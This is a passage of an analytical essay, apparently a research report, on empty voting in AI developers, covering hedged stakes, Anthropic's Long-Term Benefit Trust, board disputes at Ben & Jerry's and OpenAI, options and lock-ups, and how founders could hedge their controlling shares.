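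Spamann's model has a security that pays 1 if its holders vote for the right decision and 0 if they don't, and a derivative that pays the opposite. Pension funds and similar investors trade both for reasons unrelated to the vote. Dealers see only the total orders and set prices equal to the payoff they expect. If the dealers always expected sabotage, the security would be almost free, and a hedge fund could buy it and vote for the right decision. If they never expected sabotage, the derivative would be almost free, and the fund could buy plenty of it and vote for the wrong decision. The fund therefore votes sometimes for the right decision and sometimes for the wrong one, and the dealers can never be sure which to expect. Its profits come from the pension funds and similar investors, who trade at prices that turn out to be wrong.

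Under some simplifying assumptions, Spamann derives the fund's stake, *x*, and the chance that the company makes the wrong decision:

*x* = Δ / 16*c*

Chance of the wrong decision = *x* (½ − 2*c*)

Here Δ is how much ordinary investors' demand for the derivative varies, as a fraction of all the securities, and *c* measures the fund's trading costs. If Δ is 0.32 and *c* is 0.1, the fund buys 20 percent of the securities. It also buys derivatives covering either 4 percent or 36 percent. When they cover 36 percent, the fund has more insurance than securities and votes for the wrong decision. The company makes the wrong decision 6 percent of the time. Halving Δ to 0.16 would halve both the fund's stake and the chance of a wrong decision, because there would be less ordinary trading to conceal the fund's own.

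The fund profits because it knows how it will vote and can secretly bet on the result. Trustees also know how they will vote, but they can't profit from that knowledge unless they, or someone they tell, take a position.

Secrecy is also central to *On Derivatives Markets and Social Welfare* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2013). Economists usually analyse a market by looking for prices at which everybody who wants to buy or sell can do so. Barry and colleagues show that such prices almost never exist when votes can trade separately from shares. They look instead for a "core outcome", in which no group of traders could make itself better off overall by acting differently. Core outcomes always exist and are efficient, but reaching them depends on the major traders knowing each other's votes and economic interests. Barry and colleagues therefore favour mandatory disclosure.

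Speit and Voss (2020), in *Shareholder Votes on Sale*, are less optimistic about disclosure. They find that votes sell for too little even when the buyer's motives are obvious, so a hostile buyer doesn't need secrecy. This fits Hu and Black's point that small shareholders have a reason to sell cheaply as a large block grows. The Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids the problems of secrecy and underpriced votes, because its lack of a stake is public and its votes aren't for sale on any market.

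### What changes when the aim is to protect outsiders

These models measure a vote by its effect on the company's investors or the people trading with them. In Spamann's model, a trustee who blocks a profitable but dangerous AI release has voted for the "wrong" decision. This is a serious limitation when the trustee's vote is meant to protect people who own no shares.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model that would add $20 billion to its value. The release also carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 billion. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested. Even if an accident wiped out the company, they would bear only about $10 billion of the expected harm. Their expected net gain is about $10 billion, so they should vote for the release, although it leaves society as a whole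 $30 billion worse off in expectation.

Easterbrook and Fischel's argument for shareholder votes works when contracts and laws protect everyone else, so that shareholders bear the remaining gains and losses. It is weak for an AI developer because the public bears most of the loss from an accident and has no vote. Some of the control over dangerous releases should go to the public or to someone acting for it, by the same logic that gives lenders control of an insolvent company.

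This is a good reason to limit shareholders' votes, but a weaker reason to trust trustees. Giving trustees the decision takes it away from people who would profit from the release, but it doesn't give anyone a financial reason to refuse. The trustees also need to know more about the danger than shareholders do, or at least choose directors who know more. Otherwise they may block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

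### Having no stake is different from having an adverse one

The table compares the financial interests of the same voters across several decisions, which shows most clearly how a trustee differs from a hedged investor. The voter with a short position gains when the company's shares fall, and none of the voters has other relevant interests.

| Decision | Better for the public | Ordinary shareholder gains from | Short voter gains from | Trustee with no stake gains from |
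|---|---|---|---|---|
| A release that adds $20 billion to the company but does greater harm to the public | Refusal | Approval | Refusal | Neither |
| A harmless release that adds $20 billion | Approval | Approval | Refusal | Neither |
| A careless release that harms the public and costs the company $20 billion | Refusal | Refusal | Approval | Neither |

The short voter shares the public's interest in blocking the profitable but harmful release, but only by coincidence. A short voter would also block useful products and approve careless ones that hurt both the company and the public. Ordinary shareholders do better, because their interests match the public's except when harming people is profitable. A trustee has no financial reason to vote either way on any of these three kinds of release.

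How voters got their votes usually helps distinguish a trustee from a hedged investor whose net interest is exactly zero. Anthropic gave the trustees their votes, while a fund has to pay for its votes, as Perry did at Mylan. Few funds would pay for votes without expecting to gain from using them, so a fund whose positions in a company add up to zero probably has a related interest elsewhere. That isn't certain, because some investors hedge shares they have owned for years simply to reduce their risk.

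The argument that a trust is an empty voter is therefore only partly right. Trustees may be careless, and a small outside benefit may tempt them. But a trustee with no outside interests doesn't gain from the company's failure or from harm to the public. If the trustee acquires such an interest, the trust poses the same problem as a hedged fund, and possibly a worse one, because it has far more power over the board than a fund is likely to get.

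### Fried's warning from Ben & Jerry's

Trustees might still do damage without bad motives. Critics of safety boards usually expect them to do too little, because investors, business partners and employees will press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that these boards might also do too much. No pay scheme can reward board members for something as open-ended as benefiting humanity, and investors can't replace members who choose their own successors. Such a board could hurt investors and set back its own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

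Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and became its only shareholder. As part of the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-member board with nine independent directors. Those nine chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of the nine. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

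For two decades, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors had pushed for this against Unilever's wishes. Unilever insisted on adding to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly objected.

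At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in Israel and the United States. Unilever settled with the licensee in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted the sales to stop, but after the settlement the licensee no longer needed Ben & Jerry's permission to continue them.

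Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

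It is hard to say how much the boycott cost Unilever's shareholders. Fried and Reiter put the fall in the company's value at almost $10 billion over a very short period, but Unilever also published disappointing results at that time. Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, long enough for many other things to have affected the price. The dispute surely caused some of the loss.

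Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 as the same kind of failure. The directors put the investors' money at risk without getting the change they wanted, and several prominent safety researchers later left. During the dispute, one director reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Ordinary shareholders would rarely accept that. But OpenAI had warned its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", so they had agreed to a board that might put the mission first.

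### How far do these failures apply to a safety trust?

Neither board was trying to profit from a falling share price, so these cases are weak evidence about how hedged voters behave. They are better evidence that people without a stake may misjudge costs or give them too little attention. Unlike the later directors, Ben & Jerry's founders had their own money at stake. Before 2000 they controlled the company through high-vote shares and were also its largest shareholders. As Fried and Reiter point out, a social cause that reduced profits cost the founders money, so they had to value the cause enough to pay their share.

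But having a stake didn't make the founders good managers of shareholders' money. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak. And a director who owned Unilever shares might still have supported the boycott out of conviction. A stake makes people consider the money a decision could lose them, but they may still go ahead.

Both boards also failed partly because they lacked powers they needed to carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors could influence the announcement, but Unilever could transfer the Israeli business, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but not make the staff stay. Fried and Reiter suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Anthropic's trust is similarly limited, because it can choose directors but can't run the company or make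 its researchers stay.

A rule against owning the company's shares isn't enough to make a guardian disinterested, because other interests can also affect them. Mittal also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that received support from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. A later settlement with Unilever let her choose which human rights organisations would receive $5 million, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. None of this shows that she acted for private benefit.

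Fried and Reiter draw on only three companies, and the third, Anthropic, had not had a public crisis when they wrote. They concede that guardians might work well for long periods, and they don't claim to know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their evidence supports the warning that self-appointed guardians can backfire, but it doesn't show how often they will.

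They make another argument that doesn't depend on counting failures. If only one or two AI developers have guardians, their competitors can take up any projects the guardians reject, so the public may gain little. The objection is strong where rivals could build much the same model at about the same time. It is weaker where the danger comes from one company's carelessness, such as poor security or a badly tested model, because competitors can't cause that particular accident.

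### Evidence from companies that foundations control

Defenders of safety trusts can point to large companies that have done well under foundations or trusts. A charitable trust that supports a school controls The Hershey Company with about 80 percent of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Denmark has many other foundation-controlled companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. The scholars Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen have studied how foundations govern them.

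Fried and Reiter don't find these examples reassuring. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims also depend on the company's profits. Research they cite concludes that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as competing companies do. So these controllers want roughly what other shareholders want. Even so, they note research showing that the trust's control of Hershey has had costs for investors.

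Successful foundation-owned companies are good evidence that a self-appointed board can control a business for a long time without ruining it, but they are poor evidence about a body that has no financial stake and may have to give up profit for safety. The OpenAI Foundation is somewhere in between. Like Novo Nordisk's owner, it has a large financial stake in the company it controls, but its mission may require it to stop the company from making more money.

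The German engineering group Bosch is a closer match for Anthropic's trust, at least in how it separates votes from money. A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of Bosch's equity but has no control, while a separate industrial trust has 93 percent of the votes. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia made a similar division in 2022, when its owners gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the rest to a nonprofit. These companies show that an almost complete separation is workable. But neither has ordinary investors who might lose money when the trustees put another goal ahead of profit, so neither has had to manage the conflict that an AI developer faces.

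### What has to replace the financial motive

A trust with no financial stake needs other ways to make its trustees careful. John Morley and two Wilson Sonsini lawyers, who advised Anthropic on its trust, explained their approach in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They described the trust as a modest experiment that should let the company seek both profit and the public good. The article covers the trust's original design, parts of which have since changed.

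The trustees' main legal duty is to the trust's purpose, which mirrors the company's. They must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. This gives them wide discretion. Fried and Reiter observe that Anthropic's trustees and their directors never have to ignore investors' interests and could always put those interests first. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. A breach of a narrower duty is easier to identify, although such a duty may also lead to decisions that are harsher for investors.

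Trustees also need information to carry out this duty. The 2023 agreement lets them request any information and resources they reasonably need for the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect confidential customer information, or when the burden of a request would clearly outweigh its benefit. The right is broad, but trustees have to know enough to ask, and the company has the advantage in a disagreement because it holds the records.

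Careful selection matters more for trustees than for ordinary shareholders, because a financial stake gives even a poorly chosen voter some reason to be careful. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and those trustees have the power to appoint later ones. Morley and the other lawyers compare this to the way a hospital's directors choose their successors. This arrangement keeps hedge funds out, but it can't guarantee that later trustees will share the founders' view of the mission. For example, nobody at Unilever in 2000 seems to have expected that the quiet board it accepted would later start a public fight over Israeli policy.

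One-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who neglects the work or makes poor decisions. They are less useful if all the trustees make the same mistake, because someone outside the trust then needs a way to remove them. But that person could also remove trustees who were doing their job. Fried and Reiter valued the investors' old "kill switch" because the threat would discourage trustees from going too far. If the founders and employees now hold that power instead, as the October 2026 filing suggests, investors have lost much of this protection. The trustees would also depend on the goodwill of the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

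Enforcement is the weakest of these replacements. A purpose trust has no individual beneficiaries who can complain if the trustees fail them. Under the 2023 design, the company and long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but both have money at stake, so they are more likely to sue trustees who block a profitable release than trustees who allow a dangerous one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act as public enforcers for OpenAI's Foundation, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, resources or political strength to do so. Neither arrangement clearly lets people who might be harmed by an unsafe model sue the guardians themselves.

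## Could an outside investor build a hedged voting stake in an AI developer?

An outside investor could build a hedged voting stake in Anthropic, but a sizeable one would be expensive and would not normally change the outcome of a vote. At the share price of 2 December 2026, 5 percent of the Class A shares cost about $42 billion and carried about 2.5 percent of the general vote. OpenAI is still privately held, so an outside investor would struggle to get votes and to hedge them.

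### Which trades move votes?

Most of the ways to bet on Anthropic's shares transfer price risk and leave the votes where they were.

| Trade | Does it move votes? | Does it move price risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Share loan | Yes, to the borrower | No |
| Short sale of borrowed shares | Yes, from the lender to the new buyer | Yes |
| Listed option | Only if someone exercises it | Yes |
| Leveraged or inverse fund | No | Yes |
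| Perpetual contract | No | Yes |
| Tokenised share | Usually not to the token's holder | Yes |
| Special-purpose vehicle | To the vehicle's manager | To the vehicle's investors |
| Forward sale | Only on delivery | Usually from the day of signing |

A hedged voter needs one trade that brings votes and another that removes risk. For Anthropic, removing risk became much easier on 23 November, when exchanges including Cboe and Nasdaq listed options on its shares (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that traders had exchanged almost 500,000 contracts for about $250 million by noon the next day. A contract normally covers 100 shares, so these covered up to 50 million. Fewer positions were probably still open at the end of the day, because some traders buy and sell within hours.

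The brokerage IG soon launched Anthropic options that expire daily (Investment Week, *IG unveils 'world's first' daily Anthropic options*, 2026). The exchange operator CME plans to offer Anthropic futures from 21 December (Moadel, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, 2026). Before the listing, fund companies had also prepared ten leveraged funds, half of them designed to gain when Anthropic's shares fall. FitzGerald (*The "Jensen Effect"*, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg analyst who had never before seen the short side of such a fund attract more interest than the long side.

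These funds may still affect who votes. A leveraged fund gets its exposure through derivatives, often from a bank. The bank may hedge by buying shares, as TCI's banks did at CSX, which gives it votes. A bank that provides derivatives to an inverse fund has the opposite risk and would usually hedge by selling shares short.

### Perpetual contracts and tokenised shares

Traders on crypto exchanges were betting on Anthropic's value before it had any public shares, mostly through perpetual contracts, which are futures with no expiry date. An ordinary future has to match the share price when it expires, while a perpetual contract relies on regular "funding" payments to keep its price near a reference value. When the contract trades above that value, holders of long positions pay holders of short ones, which gives traders a reason to sell until the gap narrows.

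The payments could be very large while Anthropic was private, because nobody could freely buy its shares and sell the contract against them. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* describes contracts that implied a company value of $1.06 trillion when the reference value was about $934 billion. Short sellers collected the payments resulting from this gap of more than 13 percent. An Anthropic shareholder who hedged with a short position would therefore have earned money from the hedge, at least while the gap lasted.

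The market was too small to hedge much, though. Two days before the listing, open positions on the exchanges Binance and Hyperliquid totalled about $422 million, or about 0.025 percent of the $1.7 trillion company value that contract prices implied (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest*, 2026). The total had grown fivefold from $85.8 million on 2 November. Hyperliquid also hosted an options market on Anthropic before the listing (Lai, *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market*, 2026). In the United States, the prediction market Kalshi launched a perpetual contract on Anthropic in the week after the listing (Bulusu, *Kalshi launches Anthropic perps, adds eight more major corporate contracts*, 2026).

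A tokenised share is a digital token whose price follows a real share. About 120,000 people held tokenised Anthropic shares on the Solana blockchain six days after the listing, according to the Korean news article *앤트로픽, 공모가 밑돌았는데 솔라나 토큰화 주식 보유자는 6일 만에 약 12만 명* (채, 2026). The amount of money involved could still be small, because many holders may own only a fraction of one share. Issuers often buy real shares to back the tokens and pass on the gains and losses but not the votes. An issuer that voted the backing shares itself would be an empty voter, since its customers would bear all the risk.

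### Getting exposure to a private company

OpenAI has no listed shares or options, and the market for perpetual futures tied to it is tiny. EconoTimes reports that open positions in OpenAI-linked contracts came to $27.8 million on 2 November. That is about 0.002 percent of the company's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. An investor with 5 percent of OpenAI would have $62.5 billion to hedge, more than 2,000 times the value of all those open positions.

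The votes are also hard to get. One way to get them is through a special-purpose vehicle, a company whose only significant asset is a block of the developer's shares. Outside investors buy interests in the vehicle and bear the price risk, while its manager usually decides how to vote. Managers often take a fee and part of the profits but may invest little of their own money, so their voting power can far exceed their economic interest.

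Another route is a forward sale, in which an employee or early investor takes money now and promises to hand over shares once the company allows it. The buyer usually bears the price risk from signing, but the seller stays on the company's register and can vote until delivery. The buyer also risks the seller never delivering.

Both arrangements depend on the company tolerating them. OpenAI warned investors in 2025 that nobody could transfer its shares, directly or through a vehicle, without its written consent, and that it would not recognise unauthorised sales. Because these deals are private, nobody has a reliable total. They probably spread economic exposure widely without giving many outsiders a vote.

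### How lock-ups limit the supply of shares

When a company lists, its existing holders usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a set period, so that heavy selling does not depress the price. Lock-ups also commonly forbid lending. Shares under these restrictions therefore cannot supply votes to a borrower or help a dealer hedge.

Almost all the shares in Anthropic's offering were new. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of the first 980 million, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the company then had about 7.73 billion Class A and 5.64 billion Class N shares. Options, stock units and convertible notes could create several billion more, which probably explains why other figures for the company imply a total of about 17 billion shares.

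Most companies end their lock-ups on a single day, about 180 days after listing. Anthropic spread its releases over 23 dates up to November 2027. The table uses MarketWatch's figures to show the largest number of shares that could become tradable on each date. The last column compares the total with 5 percent of today's Class A, which is about 387 million shares.

| Date | Newly tradable shares | Total tradable | 5% of Class A as a share of that total |
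|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 1.127 billion sold in the offering, plus 315 million | 1.44 billion | 27% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 22% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 19% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 16% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 14% |
| Just after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 9% |

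Some of the released shares are Class N. Their conversion on sale would enlarge Class A, so 5 percent of Class A would then be somewhat more than 387 million shares. The founders are the last who can sell, and Dario and Daniela Amodei reportedly must wait until the first-quarter results of 2027 or 17 May 2027, whichever comes first.

Only some tradable shares are available to borrow. Hu and Black reported a rough guess of 20 percent for large companies. At that rate, a borrower could get about 290 million Anthropic shares in early December, too few for a 5 percent block. The number would pass 387 million after the January 5 release. This estimate may not fit a newly listed company, but the supply of shares to lend should be much larger by Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company, presumably in 2027.

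### How much are investors selling short?

Short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back, is a rough guide to how much of the lending supply is already in use. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported an increase in late November 2026. An increase was to be expected, because no one could have sold the shares short before 19 November.

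There was no official count of Anthropic shares sold short by 5 December. Brokers' official figures come out twice a month, around eleven days after the date they cover, according to ORTEX, which sells its own daily estimates. The counts are for the middle and end of each month, so the first to include Anthropic should be for 30 November and appear around 11 December.

Even an accurate count of shares sold short would reveal little about empty voting. A fund that owns 100 million shares and has shorted 100 million adds the same amount to short interest as an investor who owns none and has shorted 100 million because they expect the price to fall. Telling them apart requires knowing what else each short seller owns.

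### What a hedged 5 percent would take

A fund that wanted 5 percent of Class A, the level at which American disclosure rules begin to matter, would need 387 million shares. At the 2 December price of $109.92 that Moadel gives, they would cost $42.5 billion. The price has ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 since the listing, which puts the cost between $29 billion and $44 billion. These figures understate the cost, because buying more than a quarter of all tradable shares would push the price up.

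The fund would have about 2.5 percent of the general vote and own 2.9 percent of the company, counting Class N.

Hedging with put options alone would be expensive. On 24 November, with the shares at $77, one trader paid $6.85 each for puts that allowed the holder to sell at $75 until mid-December. At that price, protecting 387 million shares for less than a month would have cost $2.6 billion, or about 9 percent of their value. The puts were expensive because traders expected large price swings. Inquisitr gives an implied volatility of 96, or a typical daily move of about 6 percent.

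A collar reduces that cost because the fund also sells calls. The Black–Scholes option-pricing formula values a $100 put and a $125 call at about $9.30 each. This rough estimate uses the 2 December share price, a volatility of 96 percent, an interest rate of 4 percent and an expiry date of 15 January. The fund could therefore buy the put and sell the call for almost nothing up front. It would then lose at most $9.92 a share by the expiry date and gain at most $15.08.

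The put's delta is about −0.32 and the sold call's is about −0.42. Each collared share therefore leaves the fund with the risk of about 0.26 of a share:

1 − 0.32 − 0.42 = 0.26

The fund's 387 million shares would count as about 100 million, or 0.75 percent of the company. The fund would still have 2.5 percent of the general vote, more than three times its economic interest. Real option prices differ between strikes in ways this estimate leaves out, so the limits of the collar would vary.

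The exchanges might not be able to handle such a trade. The fund would need about 3.9 million put contracts and as many calls, but fewer than 500,000 contracts of all kinds were traded on the morning of 24 November. The fund would more likely arrange the collar with a bank, which would offset its own risk by borrowing and selling short about 286 million shares. The supply of shares to lend therefore also limits the size of the collar.

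Borrowing the shares over the record date would be far cheaper if enough were available. The next table compares the methods for the same 387 million votes. Hu and Black found that a 0.2 percent fee is typical for large companies. The 10 percent fee is an assumption for a new, heavily shorted stock, since Anthropic's actual fee is not public.

| Method | Approximate cost | Remaining economic interest |
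|---|---|---|
| Borrow for one day at 0.2% a year | $230,000 | None |
| Borrow for one day at 10% a year | $12 million | None |
| Buy, and hedge fully through banks at the rate Perry paid at Mylan | $500 million | Close to none |
| Buy, with the collar described above | Almost nothing up front, but no gains above $125 | 0.75% of the company |

A borrower also has to hand over collateral worth slightly more than the shares, about $43 billion here, and gets it back when the loan ends. Few investors could raise that much, even for a day, and Regulation T would rule out many American brokers as lenders.

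The fund would gain very little influence for these costs except in a founder deadlock, when its block would have 5 percent of the general vote. A smaller block would cost proportionally less but give it even less influence.

### What option prices reveal about a vote

Researchers can also use option prices to estimate what the market pays for a vote, by comparing a real share with a "synthetic" one built from options. To build one, an investor buys a call and sells a put with the same strike price, *K*, and the same expiry date. At expiry, the investor pays *K* for one share whether the share price is above or below *K*. If it is above, the investor exercises the call. If it is below, the put's owner exercises the put, and the investor has to buy the share.

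The cost of arranging this today is the price of the call, *C*, minus the price of the put, *P*, plus the money that has to be set aside now to pay *K* later:

Synthetic share = *C* − *P* + *K*/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate and *T* is the time to expiry in years. The synthetic share has the same price risk as a real one but carries no vote, earns no dividend and cannot be lent out before expiry. The rest of the difference in price should therefore be the value of the vote during that time:

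Value of the vote = share price − synthetic share − dividends − lending income

For example, suppose a share costs $110, a call at $110 costs $14.60 and a put at $110 costs $14.20. If $109.50 in the bank would grow to $110 by the expiry date, the synthetic share costs $109.90. The real share costs 10 cents more. If its owner could earn 7 cents by lending it and expects no dividend, the vote is worth 3 cents.

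Avner Kalay, Oguzhan Karakas and Shagun Pant applied this method to American stocks in *The Market Value of Corporate Votes*, a 2014 article in the *Journal of Finance*. They matched calls and puts on the same share, then corrected for dividends and for the owner's right to exercise an American stock option early. On average, the real share cost a small fraction of one percent more than the synthetic one. The gap was larger for options with longer to run, as expected if a synthetic share gives up more votes the longer it lasts. It also widened around special shareholder meetings, especially contested ones, and around takeovers and hedge fund campaigns.

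The gap's growth before contested meetings is good evidence that it partly reflects the value of votes, because a pricing error would have no obvious reason to grow then. Lending income is harder to rule out as an explanation, because demand to borrow shares can also rise before these meetings, and a researcher who underestimates the lending fee will count some of it as the value of the vote.

At Anthropic, the value of a vote should be close to zero while the founders agree, since no number of Class A votes can change the result of an ordinary vote. The value could rise if traders expected a deadlock. If a vote would be worth $1 in a deadlock and traders see a 1 percent chance of one before the options expire, the vote is worth about 1 cent today. News that several founders had fallen out might raise that chance to 20 percent, and the value to 20 cents. A separate Class A vote on a charter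 amendment could also raise the value.

A change that small would be hard to detect in such a volatile stock. If the yearly lending fee is between 5 and 10 percent, uncertainty about six weeks of lending income alone is about 65 cents a share. Still, options are the only practical market test, because Anthropic's non-voting Class N has no public price. With TELUS, anyone could compare the prices of the voting and non-voting shares, since both traded publicly.

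### The investor who needs no vote

An investor who wants to profit from trouble at an AI developer has little reason to spend $42 billion on votes. It is much cheaper to short the shares or buy puts and wait for a safety incident, a leak of secret model files or a damaging lawsuit. The investor could also try to cause such an event, for instance by paying researchers to look for flaws in the company's models.

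The trader who bought $75 puts on 24 November spent $7.5 million on almost 11,000 contracts. If the shares were at $60 at expiry, the puts would pay about $16.5 million, a profit of $9 million. The trade breaks even at $68.15, about 11 percent below the share price at the time. Nothing suggests that the trader planned to do more than wait for the price to fall. A modest scandal may not make such a trade profitable, because the options are already priced for large swings and the shares have to fall a long way before the buyer makes money.

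By early December 2026, no public evidence showed that anyone had profited from harming Anthropic or OpenAI in this way. Heavy trading in puts and inverse funds is weak evidence of it, since many investors thought the shares were too expensive. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13 percent on 24 November for no clear reason, and Inquisitr reports that option traders were split about what would happen next. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack* covers a related suspicion, that short sellers had attacked a hedge fund that invests in AI companies. The data firm S3 Partners found no sign of widespread predatory short selling against the fund's holdings and blamed the fund's losses on borrowed money and crowded trades.

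Evidence from other industries shows that the strategy is possible. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against the shares, published the flaws and agreed to pay MedSec based on how well the trade did. The shares fell about 5 percent that day. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley found more trading in put options on companies that were about to disclose a data breach than on similar companies. Somebody apparently knew about the breaches before they were disclosed, but the trades don't show who.

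American regulators later confirmed that the St. Jude devices had security weaknesses, so a short seller can expose a real danger that a company has missed or played down. That could be useful at an AI developer, where outsiders have trouble checking safety claims. But a short seller could also profit by exaggerating a flaw, or by publishing dangerous model files instead of reporting that they were poorly protected.

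A short seller could even use a small shareholding to sue. Delaware requires a shareholder to own $2 million of Anthropic stock to sue over how the directors balance interests. An investor could own that much, short far more, and gain if news of the lawsuit lowered the price. A court might refuse to let such a plaintiff represent the other shareholders, but the price could fall before the court ruled.

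## Can founders, employees and trustees shed the stake behind their own votes?

Anthropic's founders can shed almost all of the financial stake behind their votes. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the public offering to retain a say over the share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Employees have special votes that carry no financial return, and they can sell their ordinary shares separately. The trustees have no shares to shed, so the question for them is which other financial interests the rules allow.

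### How executives hedge their own shares

Executives often have most of their wealth in one company. Selling shares reduces their exposure, but it gives up votes and usually triggers tax. A collar, which limits both gains and losses on the shares, keeps the votes and can postpone the tax. A prepaid variable forward, in which a bank pays cash now for shares the executive will hand over later, can do the same.

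Suppose a share is worth $100, and the bank pays the executive $80 today for stock to be delivered in three years. If the price is then $100 or less, the executive owes the bank the whole share. If it is $120, the executive hands over $100 worth of stock and keeps $20 worth. At any price above $130, the executive keeps $30 worth. During the three years, the executive has the cash and the votes, and no exposure to a fall below $100.

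Carr Bettis, John Bizjak and Michael Lemmon published early evidence on these trades in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (2001). They studied about 90 trades by American insiders from 1996 to 1998, nearly all of them collars. Most of the insiders were chief executives, directors or other senior managers. On average, the trades covered about 36 percent of the insider's shares and cut their effective ownership by about a quarter. Bettis, Bizjak and Swaminathan Kalpathy later studied roughly 2,000 hedges from 1996 to 2006, which covered around 30 percent of the insiders' holdings.

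The typical hedger was therefore a partly empty voter who still had most of their original exposure. Alan Jagolinzer, Steven Matsunaga and Eric Yeung found in 2007 that insiders tended to sign prepaid forwards after the share price had risen strongly and before it fell. This timing is more troubling, because some of them probably expected bad news. These studies don't show how common hedging is today, because they cover only insiders who hedged and reported it, and most large American companies have since banned the practice.

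An executive who pledges shares as collateral for a loan keeps both the votes and the price risk, but the lender can demand repayment or sell the shares if the price drops too far. Suppose a founder borrows $2.2 billion against 40 million shares worth $110 each, and the loan may not exceed 60 percent of the shares' value. A 17 percent fall in the share price, to about $92, would breach that limit. Anthropic's share price moved by more than that in its first two weeks.

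A founder with such a loan would have a strong reason to avoid any decision that might suddenly lower the share price, including a costly safety delay. Ying Dou, Ronald Masulis and Jason Zein found evidence of this pressure in Taiwan, where a change in the law discouraged insiders from pledging shares. Pledging had made share price crashes more likely and was associated with less risk-taking at their companies.

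### The founders' giving pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would total $112 billion at the offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the S-1 describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They still bear every gain and loss on their shares until they donate them. A lock-up also prevents them from disposing of most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, although some become available after about 180 days. Lock-ups usually forbid hedging as well.

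*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports the 2 percent minimum. A founder who falls below it leaves the Founder LLC and would presumably count towards the five departures that start the countdown to the end of Class F. The table shows how the rule applies to a founder with 240 million shares priced at $110 each.

| Shares kept | Value | Loss if the price falls by 10% |
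|---|---|---|
| All 240 million | $26.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 48 million, after giving away 80% | $5.3 billion | $530 million |
| 4.8 million, the minimum | $530 million | $53 million |
| 4.8 million, fully hedged | $530 million | Almost nothing |

The founder has the same say over the Class F share in the first three rows. Whether the last row is the same depends on how the founders' agreement, which Anthropic filed with its S-1, defines a holding. Sataua's account of the rule doesn't mention hedged or pledged shares. If the agreement counts the shares a founder legally owns, both would qualify, because the founder still owns them unless a lender seizes the pledged shares. A test based on net economic interest would exclude hedged shares.

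The minimum holding would be easy to hedge. Hedging 4.8 million shares with put options would take 48,000 contracts, about a tenth of the number that traded by noon on the second day of Anthropic's options market. An outside investor hedging 5 percent of Class A would need 80 times as many contracts.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the LLC votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If only three remained, two would be enough. Two founders with the minimum stake would together own about 0.07 percent of Anthropic's shares and control half of the general vote.

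### Would a smaller stake make the founders safer?

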